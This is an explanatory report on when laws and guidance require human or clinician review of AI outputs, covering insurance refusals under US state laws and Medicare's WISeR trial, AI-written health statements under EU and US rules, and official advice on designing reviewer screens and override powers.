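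Both the idea and the asymmetry predate AI. Medicare also uses outside organisations to review the quality and necessity of care. Under the eCFR's *§ 476.98 Reviewer qualifications and participation*, only a doctor may make the initial decision to refuse another doctor's services, and only a dentist may do so for a dentist's, unless no such peer is available.

### State laws of 2025 and 2026

Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws in 2025 with much the same aim as California's. Arizona's law deals directly with rubber-stamping. The insurer's medical director must individually review each refusal made on medical grounds, exercise independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

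Four more states enacted laws or comprehensive restrictions between April and July 2026, according to a law firm's survey cited in PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026). The laws increasingly let insurers use AI to speed up reviews, but not to make the final decision on medical necessity without meaningful human oversight.

Georgia's SB 444, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, expressly lets AI take part in decisions, but AI may not issue an adverse determination until a qualified person has conducted a review involving a "clinical peer", usually a clinician in the same or a similar specialty. The AI may not supersede the peer's judgment. Insurers don't have to tell patients or doctors that they use AI, so a patient in Georgia may have no reason to ask whether the peer reviewed the claim or only signed the decision. Iowa has also permitted AI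 in prior authorization since July 2026.

Oklahoma has a stricter rule for patients' appeals to the companies that manage benefits for its Medicaid programme, which covers people on low incomes. Licensed or credentialed clinicians must handle the medical review of these appeals, and the companies may not use automated claim review software for them. Anyone involved in the earlier decision counts as biased, as do their subordinates.

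### Why refusals need a clinician and approvals usually don't

The main argument for the asymmetry is that a wrongful refusal harms the patient directly. If the insurer wrongly refuses the knee scan, a torn ligament may go untreated. If it wrongly approves the scan, it mostly loses money, so it has good reason to look for such mistakes. It has much less reason to look for wrongful refusals, particularly when the patient doesn't appeal.

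The asymmetry also makes clinician review practical. If an insurer's software approves 800 of 1,000 requests and a clinician spends 15 minutes on each of the rest, the review takes 50 hours instead of the 250 needed to read them all. Patients with straightforward requests get an answer at once. A Massachusetts insurer that piloted an AI tool for hip and knee procedures reported processing 88% of requests in real time, according to CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025).

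The most obvious objection is cost. Fifty hours of a doctor's time is expensive, and policyholders ultimately pay for it through their premiums. Another objection is delay, because requests that the software can't approve must now wait for one of a limited number of doctors, and those requests are likely to include the complicated cases.

The third objection, that the clinician merely signs, is the most serious. None of the rules above sets a minimum time for a review, and the clinician sees only requests that the software has declined to approve. If 90% of 200 such requests should be refused, a clinician who signs every refusal will be right 180 times and may think their judgment is accurate, but 20 patients will wrongly go without care. Patients have accused the insurer Cigna in court of having its doctors sign refusals in bulk.

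Wrongful approvals can also harm patients. Unnecessary surgery can cause infection or bleeding, and a rule that covers only refusals does not protect patients from it. This is a reason for a clinician to check a sample of automated approvals, especially for invasive procedures, but it does not justify delaying every approval.

The asymmetry seems like a sensible way to use limited clinician time. But a patient can also go without care because nobody decides the claim. A rule that covers only refusals doesn't address this problem, though California's ban on AI that "delays" care partly does.

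### How Medicare's WISeR trial works

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has seldom required prior authorization. In January 2026 CMS began testing it for 13 services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), is due to run until the end of 2031. It covers services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as epidural steroid injections for back pain, arthroscopy for arthritic knees, and skin substitutes for wounds.

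A technology company handles the requests in each state. Its software may approve a request, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. CMS's request for applications gives the example of a board-certified orthopaedic surgeon who reviews resubmitted requests for knee arthroscopy. The company should typically answer within three days, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. The doctor who made the request can resubmit it after a refusal as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician.

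Under Medicare's WISeR model, doctors may also skip the prior authorization request, treat the patient and send the bill. The contractor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a clinician or clinical reviewer examines every claim submitted this way, including those that turn out to be payable.

Medicare's ordinary claims contractors deny claims for services that the company has refused to authorise, subject to appeal, according to the Government Accountability Office's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026). The company's clinician is therefore the last person who has to look at the medical evidence before an appeal.

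This matters more than usual because of how CMS pays the companies. They receive a share of the spending that their refusals avert. CMS has built in several counterweights:

- A company earns nothing from a refusal that the doctor or patient gets overturned.
- It earns only one payment per patient for a given service, and bears the cost of resubmissions.
- CMS audits decisions, cuts the pay of companies with poor accuracy or slow answers, and can remove them from the trial.

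The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records about WISeR, found that low quality scores reduce a company's payments by only 5–10%. Suppose a company earns $100 per refusal. If it correctly refuses 1,000 requests, it earns $100,000. If it also wrongly refuses 200 requests, nobody challenges those refusals, and its pay is cut by 10%, it earns $108,000. The threat of removal may still deter the company from refusing wrongly, but as EFF points out, the basic incentive is to refuse. A clinician who works for such a company is in a worse position to act as an independent check than one whose employer earns the same whether a request is approved or refused.

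CMS was also vague at first about what the clinician must do. The law firm Reed Smith reported that at a public session in July 2025, officials gave no further detail on the nature and extent of clinical review.

### The delays and errors reported in 2026

By June 2026, doctors and patients were complaining of long waits and strange refusals. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), a KFF Health News report republished by Local News Matters, describes the case of Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who had driven to Oklahoma City for a spinal injection every quarter for years. This time it took two trips and ten hours on the road, because he learned on the first that he needed approval.

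Two refusals in the report are directly relevant to the clinician rule. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, had documented four times that a patient had no numbness, but the company cited numbness when it refused the spinal procedure. In Arizona, a doctor requested an injection in the neck and received a refusal that referred to the middle of the back. Doctors suspect AI "hallucinations", meaning invented or garbled facts. Jeremy Friese, who heads Humata Health, the Oklahoma contractor, said he hadn't heard of any. The contractors say that people make the final decisions.

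If the contractors are right, the clinician review failed in these cases, because a licensed clinician approved a refusal that the notes plainly contradicted, whether the mistake began with the software or with the reviewer. If no clinician reviewed the case, the company broke CMS's central rule. These are doctors' own accounts of individual cases, so they cannot establish how common such errors are.

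The delays are better documented. In April, the office of Senator Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, published a hospital survey in which the University of Washington's medical system reported waiting an average of 15–20 days for answers and having almost 100 patients in the queue for epidural injections.

Abe Sutton, who heads the centre that runs the trial, gave most of CMS's response. He said that WISeR "aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care" and that a backlog in payments was "currently being resolved". On the suspected AI errors, he said only that CMS appreciated feedback and would use it to help doctors and hospitals understand the process better. This puts the burden on doctors and does little to answer Webb, whose notes already contained the right information four times.

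Records released later support the complaints about delay and raise further questions about refusals. EFF found one request that went unanswered for 83 days. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. A high refusal rate does not prove error, because CMS chose services it thought doctors overused. But letters described by Hanson in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* show that CMS had doubts too. In March, the agency told Virtix that it had received complaints about blank or incomplete decision letters and about "denial patterns that raise questions". It told Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter.

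Much of the delay had little to do with AI. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* traces some of it to a failing portal in Ohio and mismatched billing in Arizona. Zyter, the Arizona contractor, told CMS that its problems were technical and hadn't affected clinical review. This distinction hardly matters to patients whose requests are stuck, because until they get a decision, there is no refusal for a clinician to review or for them to appeal.

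About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the Ohio contractor, warned CMS that its software was not ready and that, until it was, the company would approve every request automatically. Approvals, unlike denials, did not need a clinician, so approving requests was the only thing the unfinished system could do within the rules.

It is also unclear who is responsible for a bad refusal. When Think Global Health contacted the six companies, Friese suggested that CMS was better placed to discuss refusal rates, and Cohere Health in Texas also referred questions to CMS. WISeR was still running in early December 2026, under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December.

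### ERISA and Oliva's proposal

State laws such as SB 1120 don't protect every resident of the state. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the federal law on employers' benefit plans, overrides state laws that "relate to" those plans. ERISA exempts state laws that regulate insurance, but it doesn't let a state treat an employer's own plan as an insurance company.

Suppose two patients in California have the same bad knee, and the same insurer handles both requests with the same software. SB 1120 applies to the first patient because their employer bought a policy from the insurer. The second patient's employer is "self-insured", meaning it pays for its workers' care itself and hires the insurer only for administration. California cannot require that plan to have a clinician make the initial refusal.

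Under the federal Department of Labor's claims rules, an employer health plan must give specific reasons for refusing a claim. If the patient appeals a refusal that rests on medical judgment, the plan must consult a health professional with appropriate training and experience in the field. The rules don't require this before the first refusal, so if the patient doesn't appeal, a clinician may never review the claim.

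Law professor Jennifer Oliva has proposed a way around this, described in Monahan's review. A state would regulate the software as a product, much as the US government regulates high-risk medical devices, instead of regulating how a plan decides claims. A vendor would have to validate a coverage algorithm before selling it, monitor it afterwards, and disclose enough for patients to appeal. Specialised state offices with data scientists and health researchers would enforce these rules, and patients could sue.

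The legal argument is that a duty on the vendor would reach the software even in a self-insured plan, because the duty applies whoever the customer is and is therefore a law of general application. ERISA overrides laws about benefit plans, but on this argument courts have never read it to override general product-safety laws merely because a plan buys the product.

Oliva concedes that courts could disagree, because the doctrine is hard to predict. A judge might well decide that a law on software whose only purpose is to decide benefit claims is really about benefit plans. Even then, Oliva argues, the law would cover everyone outside self-insured plans, including people in Medicare Advantage. Including Medicare Advantage seems optimistic, since the Medicare statute separately overrides most state law on those plans.

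Oliva's proposal would not require a clinician to review the second neighbour's refusal either. It aims to improve the software's recommendation, which would help even when the reviewer merely signs off on it. A state worried about both bad software and careless review would want this rule as well as a clinician requirement, at least where it has the power to impose that requirement.

### What insurers, doctors and patients want

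Tahir reports that insurers have consistently denied using AI to refuse prior authorization requests. In 2025 major insurers also pledged to reform the process. According to CMS, their goals include real-time approval of most requests by 2027 and review of all clinical refusals by medical professionals. Insurers have therefore accepted the asymmetry in principle. But what they say about AI could be true even if software recommended refusals and clinicians signed them, which is what critics fear.

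The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organisation, adopted a policy in June 2023 that calls for a person to examine the patient's records before an insurer refuses care. The association wants reviewers with expertise in the service concerned and no incentive to deny it. WISeR formally requires that expertise but pays the reviewers' employer for refusals. The California Medical Association supported SB 1120, and its president said in a statement from the office of Senator Becker, the bill's author, that AI "should never replace the expertise and compassion of a trained physician".

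Patient advocates have warned about long waits and inappropriate refusals since WISeR began, according to EFF. Many patients object to prior authorization no matter who conducts it. In a January 2026 poll by KFF, a health policy organisation, 69% of insured adults called it a burden. Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher, argues that it saves money partly because waiting and inconvenience put people off. Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, also finds it ironic that CMS announced WISeR within days of celebrating insurers' promise to cut back prior authorization. On this view, a clinician who reviews refusals diligently addresses only part of the problem, because waiting burdens patients even when their care is approved.

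### When the review is mandatory

In the US, the answer depends mainly on the ground for the decision and on who pays for the care.

| Decision | Is clinician review mandatory? |
|---|---|
| Medical refusal by an insurer subject to SB 1120 | Yes. A licensed clinician competent in the clinical issues must decide |
| Medical refusal by a Medicare Advantage plan | Yes, before the plan issues the decision |
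| Refusal of prior authorization in WISeR | Yes, by a clinician with relevant expertise |
| First medical refusal by a self-insured employer plan | No, but the plan must consult a clinician on appeal |
| Refusal on a purely administrative ground, such as a lapsed policy | Generally no |
| Approval of the full request | Generally no, except when WISeR reviews a claim before payment |

The strongest case for extending mandatory clinician review is for the first refusal of a claim in a self-insured plan. Such a refusal harms the patient as much as one in a plan covered by SB 1120, and an insurer that already employs clinicians for its other customers could have them review these refusals too.

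Reviewing administrative refusals takes a different kind of competence. Someone who knows the policy records will spot a wrong cancellation date sooner than a surgeon. Requests for more documents also deserve a human check, though not necessarily by a clinician. At one Oklahoma radiology practice, reviewers asked for images that were already in the file, which anyone who opened it could have noticed.

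## Human review of AI-written health statements

The law requires human review less often for health statements than for refusals of medical insurance claims, even though a wrong statement can reach thousands of readers who never find out it was wrong. A wrongly refused claim harms one patient, who at least receives a letter. Most of the rules on health statements concern content and require publishers to have evidence for what they publish, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

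Suppose an online pharmacy uses AI to write about potassium supplements and blood pressure. The table shows when the pharmacy and some others who produce health statements would need a reviewer as of December 2026.

| Setting | Rule on the content | Must a person review it? |
|---|---|---|
| US advertising of a health product | The advertiser needs sound scientific evidence | No |
| EU advertising of a food or supplement | The EU must have authorised the health claim | No |
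| Public-interest article in the EU | General law, such as bans on misleading advertising | No, but an unreviewed article needs an AI label |
| Chatbot's answer to one user in the EU | General law | No |
| Software's recommendation to a US clinician | Medical device rules, unless the software is exempt | No, but an exemption depends on whether the clinician can review its basis |
| UK drug company's promotional material | It must be accurate, balanced and backed by evidence | Yes, under the industry's own code |

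### Evidence rules in advertising

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, expects advertisers to have "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for a health statement before they publish it. Its December 2022 guidance on health products explains that experts in the field must have conducted and evaluated the research objectively, using methods their profession accepts. For most health benefits, the FTC expects randomised controlled trials in humans. The guidance isn't binding, but it describes how the FTC applies the binding law against deceptive advertising.

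Under this standard, experts assess the research but don't have to read the advertisement. A well-supported statement is lawful even if nobody read it before publication. But if the pharmacy's AI writes that potassium tablets cure high blood pressure in a week, a doctor's signature on the advertisement won't make it lawful.

The EU is stricter about food, which includes supplements. Advertisers may generally use only the health claims on an official list, with transitional exceptions, mainly for plant substances. The European Food Safety Authority assesses the evidence for a claim before the EU lists it. "Potassium contributes to the maintenance of normal blood pressure" is on the list, but the EU has authorised no such claim for magnesium. A reviewer mostly has to compare the advertisement's wording with the list and check that the product contains enough of the nutrient. Someone without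 medical training can do this, and software can do much of it.

An authorised health statement can still be dangerous if the article around it lacks a necessary warning. For example, some common blood pressure drugs make the body retain potassium, so a patient who also takes a potassium supplement may retain enough to disturb the heart's rhythm. A pharmacist would probably notice that the warning was missing, but checking the statement against the list of authorised statements would not reveal it.

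How a statement is checked also depends on who publishes it. Perakslis, Nolen and colleagues, in *Striking a Balance*, point out that consumer technology companies largely set their own editorial standards, while drug companies face stricter rules when they communicate about health. One author works for Pfizer, and the paper's main concern is that this difference discourages drug companies from developing AI. The difference should also worry readers, because advice from less regulated companies may be checked less carefully.

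### When Article 50 requires a label

Article 50 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a general review rule for published health information. A deployer that publishes text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose if AI generated or altered it. The deployer is exempt if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk systems, but the disclosure duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

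In the full text of those guidelines, the European Commission (2026) counts public health as a matter of public interest. It gives an example similar to the pharmacy's article, in which a lifestyle website uses AI to alter parts of an article on how various diets affect a disease in middle-aged women. The pharmacy can't avoid the duty by calling its article marketing, because the exclusion for advertisements and product descriptions doesn't cover those that make health claims. The duty presumably doesn't apply to a chatbot's answer to a single customer, since the pharmacy has not published it.

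Under the European Commission's standard for human review, someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgment must deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check the facts. It isn't enough to correct the grammar, have a second AI system edit the article, or get quick approval from someone who hasn't engaged with the content. The review also has to come last. If the pharmacist signs off the potassium article and software then shortens it, dropping the warning about blood pressure drugs, the exception no longer applies.

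Editorial control is an alternative to human review, with a looser standard of competence. The European Commission describes someone, such as an editor-in-chief, who can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, including factual accuracy and the trustworthiness of sources. It doesn't say that this person must know the subject. A newspaper editor with no medical training could therefore approve the potassium article for publication without a label, provided they actually checked it, and might well miss the problem with the drugs.

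Whoever holds editorial responsibility must have ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and the European Commission wants their name and contact details to be easy to find. A reader who fell ill after relying on a published health statement would then know whom to contact.

Only the article itself binds deployers. The guidelines are the European Commission's interpretation of it, and a code of practice published in June 2026 is voluntary. The code's signatories commit to policies for human review or editorial control before publication (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). The code adds no duties beyond the act, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page.

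A pharmacy that labels an article as AI-generated may publish it without anyone having read it. For health advice, the label is a poor substitute for review, because it discloses where the text came from but doesn't help customers judge whether the tablets are safe for them. The deployer is also the first to judge whether its own review was good enough, as with the involvement thresholds in data protection law.

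### The FDA's test of a reviewable basis

When software makes a recommendation to a doctor, the doctor is usually in the loop already, because nothing happens until they prescribe or order something. In US law, this helps determine which software the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Since 2016, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has excluded some decision-support software from its definition of a medical device. One condition is that the software must let health care professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so they don't have to rely primarily on them. The exclusion doesn't cover software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly.

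Suppose hospital software recommends halving the dose of apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, for a woman with an irregular heartbeat. The US prescribing information calls for the lower dose if the patient meets at least two of three criteria: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kg or less, and having a blood creatinine level of at least 1.5 mg/dL, a sign of poor kidney function. The software shows this rule, along with her age (82), her weight (58 kg) and her normal creatinine level. Her doctor can see that the weight was recorded during an illness last year and that she has since regained 10 kg, so she needs the full dose. If the screen had shown only "high bleeding risk, reduce dose", the doctor would have had no reason to think about her weight.

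The FDA explains in guidance how it applies the condition. In the 2022 version, it recommended that developers describe the software's inputs, its logic and the data behind it in plain language. It also reasoned that in an emergency, clinicians may not have time to review the basis of a recommendation. In January 2026 the FDA made the guidance more permissive, for instance towards software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, but the condition in the statute has not changed.

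The test is whether the doctor could review the basis for the recommendation, even if they don't. A doctor who accepts the apixaban recommendation without looking at the patient's weight breaks no FDA rule, though they may breach their professional duties. Software that fails the test isn't banned, but it may have to meet the rules for medical devices. The FDA's guidance is therefore best read as setting out what developers must show the reviewer if they want to stay outside device regulation.

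### Where expert review is only recommended

Outside these rules, expert review is mostly a matter of good practice. In May 2023, the World Health Organization listed expert supervision among the safeguards it wanted for large language models in health. Medical publishers recommend it too. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical experts-in-the-loop are essential for AI trust* (2025) calls for clinical experts in the loop for patient safety decisions.

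Wolters Kluwer sells UpToDate Expert AI, a tool that answers clinicians' questions. More than 7,500 clinicians and other experts maintain the articles the tool draws from, and clinical experts test its responses for errors such as hallucinations. This is probably a good way to improve the average answer, but the company does not describe anyone approving each one. When a doctor asks about a dose, only that doctor examines the answer before acting on it.

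Drug companies go further and commonly have medical, legal and regulatory staff review promotional material. In the UK, companies that accept the industry's code of practice must have a doctor or pharmacist certify the final form of the material before they issue it. This certification is an approval action in the full sense, and it is required whether a copywriter or an AI system wrote the text.

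*As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) reports that in January 2025 Meta announced it would replace its outside fact-checkers with notes written by ordinary users. It also describes a study in which two AI systems, Perplexity and Grok, rated as true 21–28% of the posts that users' notes had called misleading. The notes may have been wrong in some of these cases, and the posts weren't only about health. Cameron Martel, a marketing researcher at Johns Hopkins, suggests that AI systems could refer breaking news and claims they can't easily verify to human fact-checkers. That would save a lot of labour, but only if the systems recognise when to do so.

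Experts are too scarce to review everything, so a deployer has to choose which statements they check. The case for an expert seems strongest when readers can't judge the statement themselves. A doctor who reads "take potassium for your blood pressure" will think of the patient's kidneys and other drugs, but most customers won't. The case is also stronger for advice about treatment or dose, because people act on it directly, and where the evidence is disputed, because a non-expert may not know that the one trial cited is an outlier. It is stronger, too, when the harm from an error is hard to undo. If an article persuades someone to stop taking apixaban and they have a stroke, a correction the next day won't help them. An editor can check the calorie count of a banana, where a mistake is much easier to correct.

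### Checking a verdict from CER

CER (Combining Evidence and Reasoning), a research system that checks health statements, shows reviewers much of what they need on its screen. *Combating Biomedical Misinformation through Multi-modal Claim Detection and Evidence-based Verification* (Barone, Romano and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "COVID-19 is deadly". For this statement, the screen shows a verdict of "likely true", a confidence score of 85.75%, a written justification, and five numbered pieces of scientific evidence with links to read more.

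A companion paper, *Combining Evidence and Reasoning for Biomedical Fact-Checking* (Barone, Romano and colleagues, 2025), explains how the system checks a health statement. The system searches the abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for passages related to the statement. A large language model writes a justification from those passages. A separate classifier then uses the passages and the justification to label the statement true, false or lacking enough evidence.

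A reviewer would first want to know whether the cited studies exist. CER makes this easier to check because its numbered sources come from a real database, not from a language model's memory. The reviewer should still check whether any of the studies has since been retracted. The justification is less reliable than the citations, because Barone and colleagues acknowledge that the models that write it can produce plausible but incorrect information. When they tried a smaller medical model for this step, it returned a string of web page titles, including some attributed to a veterinary site, instead of an explanation.

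It is harder to check whether the study supports the statement, as the COVID-19 example shows. The first source describes a virus that "spreads at such a deadly rate" that the World Health Organization declared an emergency. "Deadly" here refers to how fast the virus spread, and the displayed part of the justification is also about the emergency and the transmission rate, not deaths. The verdict is right, but a reviewer who confirmed only that the source was real and on topic would have approved it on weak evidence. The same habit could let through a false verdict on a less obvious statement, such as one about potassium.

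CER also works from abstracts, which leave out details. An abstract might report that potassium lowered blood pressure without mentioning that the trial excluded people with kidney disease. The system sends only a few passages to its later stages, so the reviewer needs some independent knowledge of the field, or a separate search, to notice that a large contrary trial is missing.

The justification isn't easy to trace back to its sources either. The published prompt includes this instruction to the language model about the evidence: "Use it but don't refer to it in your answer." A reviewer who doubts one sentence therefore has to search all the sources for its origin. Since a different model issues the verdict, the reviewer should also check that the justification agrees with it.

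CER's confidence score looks more precise than the evidence justifies. Barone and colleagues evaluate CER's verdicts mainly with F1, which combines precision (how often a given label is correct) with recall (how many of the statements that deserve the label receive it). The best version scored 69.9% on health questions that people search for online. It scored 95.2% on a set of biomedical research questions, but labelling every statement in that set "true" would have scored 90.3%. None of these figures measures whether the confidence scores are calibrated.

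The published screens have no button for approving or rejecting the verdict and no field for a reason. A deployer that wanted human-in-the-loop review would have to add both and pay for the reviewer's time. If the pharmacy's article makes 12 health statements and CER finds five sources for each, a reviewer who spends three minutes per abstract needs three hours for the abstracts alone.

### Why experts struggled to reach a verdict

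A rule that an expert must approve each health statement relies on experts being able to tell which statements the evidence supports. Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decide less, communicate more*, tested this with five clinical experts who had experience reviewing medical articles. The statements came from posts on the discussion site Reddit by people with particular health conditions. For each statement, the experts saw the full post, a summary of the patient group, treatment and outcome, and the abstracts of ten randomised trials that software had retrieved. They rated each abstract's relevance, gave a verdict based on the trials alone, and could then give another based on their own clinical experience.

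The researchers ran three rounds and met with the experts for a total of four hours to discuss disagreements and refine the instructions. In the final round, each of the five experts judged the same five statements. In 20 of the 25 judgments, the expert found no relevant abstract. All five experts agreed on this for three statements. For the other two, five of the ten judgments were "no relevant abstracts" and the other five were verdicts of some kind.

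Often no trial exists that would settle the question. One statement was about grapefruit and the drug oxcarbazepine in people with epilepsy, a combination that no trial had tested. Other trials would be unethical, such as one that assigned people to smoke, or would have too little medical use for anyone to run them.

Joseph and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They considered about 0.5 reasonable for this task.

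| What the experts judged | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Whether the trial tested the relevant treatment | 0.71 |
| Whether it studied the relevant patients | 0.42 |
| Whether it measured the relevant outcome | 0.20 |
| Verdict based on the trials | 0.12 |
| Verdict based on the expert's own experience | −0.18 |

The chance-corrected agreement score of 0.12 makes the experts look more divided than they were, since their actual rate of agreement works out at roughly 70%. The score is low because four-fifths of the judgments were "no relevant abstracts", so experts who answered at random in those proportions would have matched about two-thirds of the time. Most of the actual agreement was that the trials couldn't settle the matter. When the experts relied on their own experience instead, they agreed less than chance would predict.

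The experts disagreed partly because some statements were vague. One patient wrote that herbs were proven to help with "regulating the cycle", and the experts couldn't tell whether this meant milder symptoms or no periods. They also applied different standards. Another post suggested pineapple juice for sinus problems, which was false if the writer expected relief within days. One expert might call that a minor inaccuracy because the juice may help a little, while another might call it a dangerous promise. Joseph and colleagues found that the experts often gave similar written explanations even when their labels differed, and often accepted one another's reasoning.

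Five statements are a small sample, and the experts saw only randomised trials that software had chosen, so they may have missed better evidence. Patients' posts are also harder to check than most AI-written articles, because the pharmacy can rewrite its own article until each sentence is clear enough to check but can't rewrite a stranger's post.

### What an expert should be asked to approve

These results suggest that a rule saying only "an expert must approve" is incomplete, because it doesn't tell reviewers how to handle statements that the evidence doesn't settle. They don't show that expert review is useless. If the form offers only "true" and "false", a reviewer can't honestly answer for a statement that no study has tested. The form needs a third option, "the evidence doesn't settle this", which requires the pharmacy to remove the sentence or rewrite it to admit the uncertainty. Joseph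 and colleagues likewise want fact-checking systems to abstain when they find no evidence and to ask users what they mean before checking a vague statement.

The form could also include narrower questions, since the experts agreed far more on whether a trial had tested the right treatment than on the final verdict. For the potassium article, the reviewer could record which study supports each sentence, whether it tested supplements or only diet, whether its participants resembled the pharmacy's customers, and what it measured. A second reviewer could then see where they disagreed. Reviewers would still need to use judgment, because even the experts had low agreement on whether the study measured the right outcome.

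One competent reviewer is probably enough for most statements. A second, independent opinion seems worthwhile where the evidence is disputed and a mistake could cause lasting harm, because approval by a single reviewer may depend mainly on which expert was on duty. The two reviewers can approve a revised sentence without agreeing on how false the original was. In the pineapple case, both experts could probably have approved "Pineapple juice may ease sinus inflammation slightly, but it won't work quickly and isn't a substitute for treatment", provided they found evidence for the first half.

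## What official guidance asks of the review process

The laws covered so far specify when a person must review an AI output but contain little about how, and several public bodies have published advice to fill that gap. An insurer that followed all of it would redesign the reviewer's screen, cap the number of files per shift, mix test cases containing deliberate errors in with the real ones, and let any reviewer stop the software.

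### Where the advice comes from

The EDPS gives the most detailed advice. Its September 2025 report describes common mistakes in human oversight and how to avoid them. In May 2026 it followed the report with a checklist that EU institutions can use to assess their own systems. The checklist does not test legal compliance. Almost nothing in it is specific to EU institutions, so an insurer could use it too.

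The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), has written a similar tool for organisations that want a person to take a real part in their decisions, so that Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply. The AP consulted on a draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March 2025. It published the final version on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). Both versions cover four themes: people, technology and design, process, and governance. The AP's press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), presents the tool as practical help. The tool isn't law, but the AP enforces the GDPR in the Netherlands and has cited the tool in *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken*, a letter about what it expects of the Dutch tax administration.

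Two formal standards are still drafts. The European one, prEN 18229-3, is meant to support the AI Act's rules on oversight. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft was published in Germany on 7 August 2026, with a comment period until 7 October. The international one, ISO/IEC DIS 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is for organisations of all kinds. It reached the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment and vote, on 24 November 2025, and the German comment period ended on 16 February 2026.

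The European draft follows Article 14 closely. DIN lists clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and on bringing the system to a safe state. The draft also has a clause on testing for automation bias, whereas the article requires only awareness of it. It sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. None of these seems to require a person to approve outputs before they take effect. The one clause on blocking unreviewed outputs concerns remote biometric identification, so a provider could presumably meet the standard without building a screen that holds refusals until someone signs them off. The EDPS and Dutch advice is more useful for the knee-scan reviewer.

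All of this is expert advice with few test results behind it. The EDPS checklist cites no experiments, and most of the studies in the EDPS report show that oversight can fail, not that a particular remedy works. The EDPS writes that empirical evidence must drive the design of oversight, and calls for standard ways to measure whether reviewers catch errors. The EDPS and the Dutch authority agree on much, but their agreement adds little support because they cite several of the same researchers and both drew on a workshop that the EDPS co-organised in September 2024. An insurer that has to build a review process now can still use the advice, but it should judge each item by the reason given for it.

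### What the reviewer should see

The EDPS wants a confidence score, a rationale in plain language, and clear evidence that every decision can be traced to its grounds. The score helps a reviewer decide how hard to look, and the rationale ("no physiotherapy found") helps them decide what to look for. Traceability lets them check the rationale, and it would help the knee patient most. If the screen showed that the software had read only pages 1 to 12 of a 16-page fax, the reviewer would know that a missing letter might be on the last four pages.

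A simple, coherent explanation can also do harm, because it may make people trust a wrong output more. The EDPS notes that many scholars therefore prefer models that people can follow directly, such as sets of rules, for high-stakes decisions. The insurer could partly do this by using AI only to read the fax, and simple arithmetic to compare the weeks of physiotherapy with the policy's minimum. A screen showing "weeks required: 6; weeks found: 0" would separate the reliable comparison from the fallible reading.

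The order, wording and colour of the information also matter. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns about anchoring, the tendency to judge everything by what one saw first, and about colours such as a red risk score that suggests guilt. Putting "REFUSE" in red at the top of the knee-scan file gives the reviewer a verdict to confirm. Writing "No physiotherapy found in pages 1–12" in ordinary type reports the same finding but leaves the reviewer to decide whether it justifies a refusal.

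The Dutch authority also wants reviewers to be able to consider facts that the software didn't use, and to correct its data. For example, a person can see that an alarming sum is the result of a misplaced comma. If reviewers can't do these things, the authority thinks the decision may still count as solely automated. The insurer's reviewer should therefore be able to phone the doctor's office.

The EDPS adds that the screen should mask sensitive data that the review doesn't strictly need. Someone reviewing a knee scan, for example, doesn't need the patient's psychiatric history. But if the masking is automated, it may also hide a page the reviewer needs, so the reviewer should be able to uncover pages and give a reason for doing so.

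### The power to disagree

Reviewers must be able to override the system when they disagree with it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends an override button that is easy to reach and a job description that explicitly mentions the power to override. The button alone is not enough, because reviewers may hesitate to overrule a system for fear of what will happen to them if it turns out to have been right.

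Rejecting an AI system's output should take a reviewer no more effort than accepting it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, wants reviewers to be able to justify accepting an output as well as rejecting it. An insurer could build on this by requiring a short reason for either decision.

One item on the EDPS checklist could work against this. It calls for a formal procedure to resolve disagreements between two reviewers, or between a reviewer and a system that reports high confidence, using a tie-breaker and, if necessary, senior management. This is reasonable for real disputes, but it gives reviewers a reason to agree with the system if disagreeing with a 95% score means having to persuade a director and agreeing takes no further work. The insurer could let the reviewer's approval of the scan take effect at once and look into the disagreement afterwards,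 since a mistaken approval mostly costs it money.

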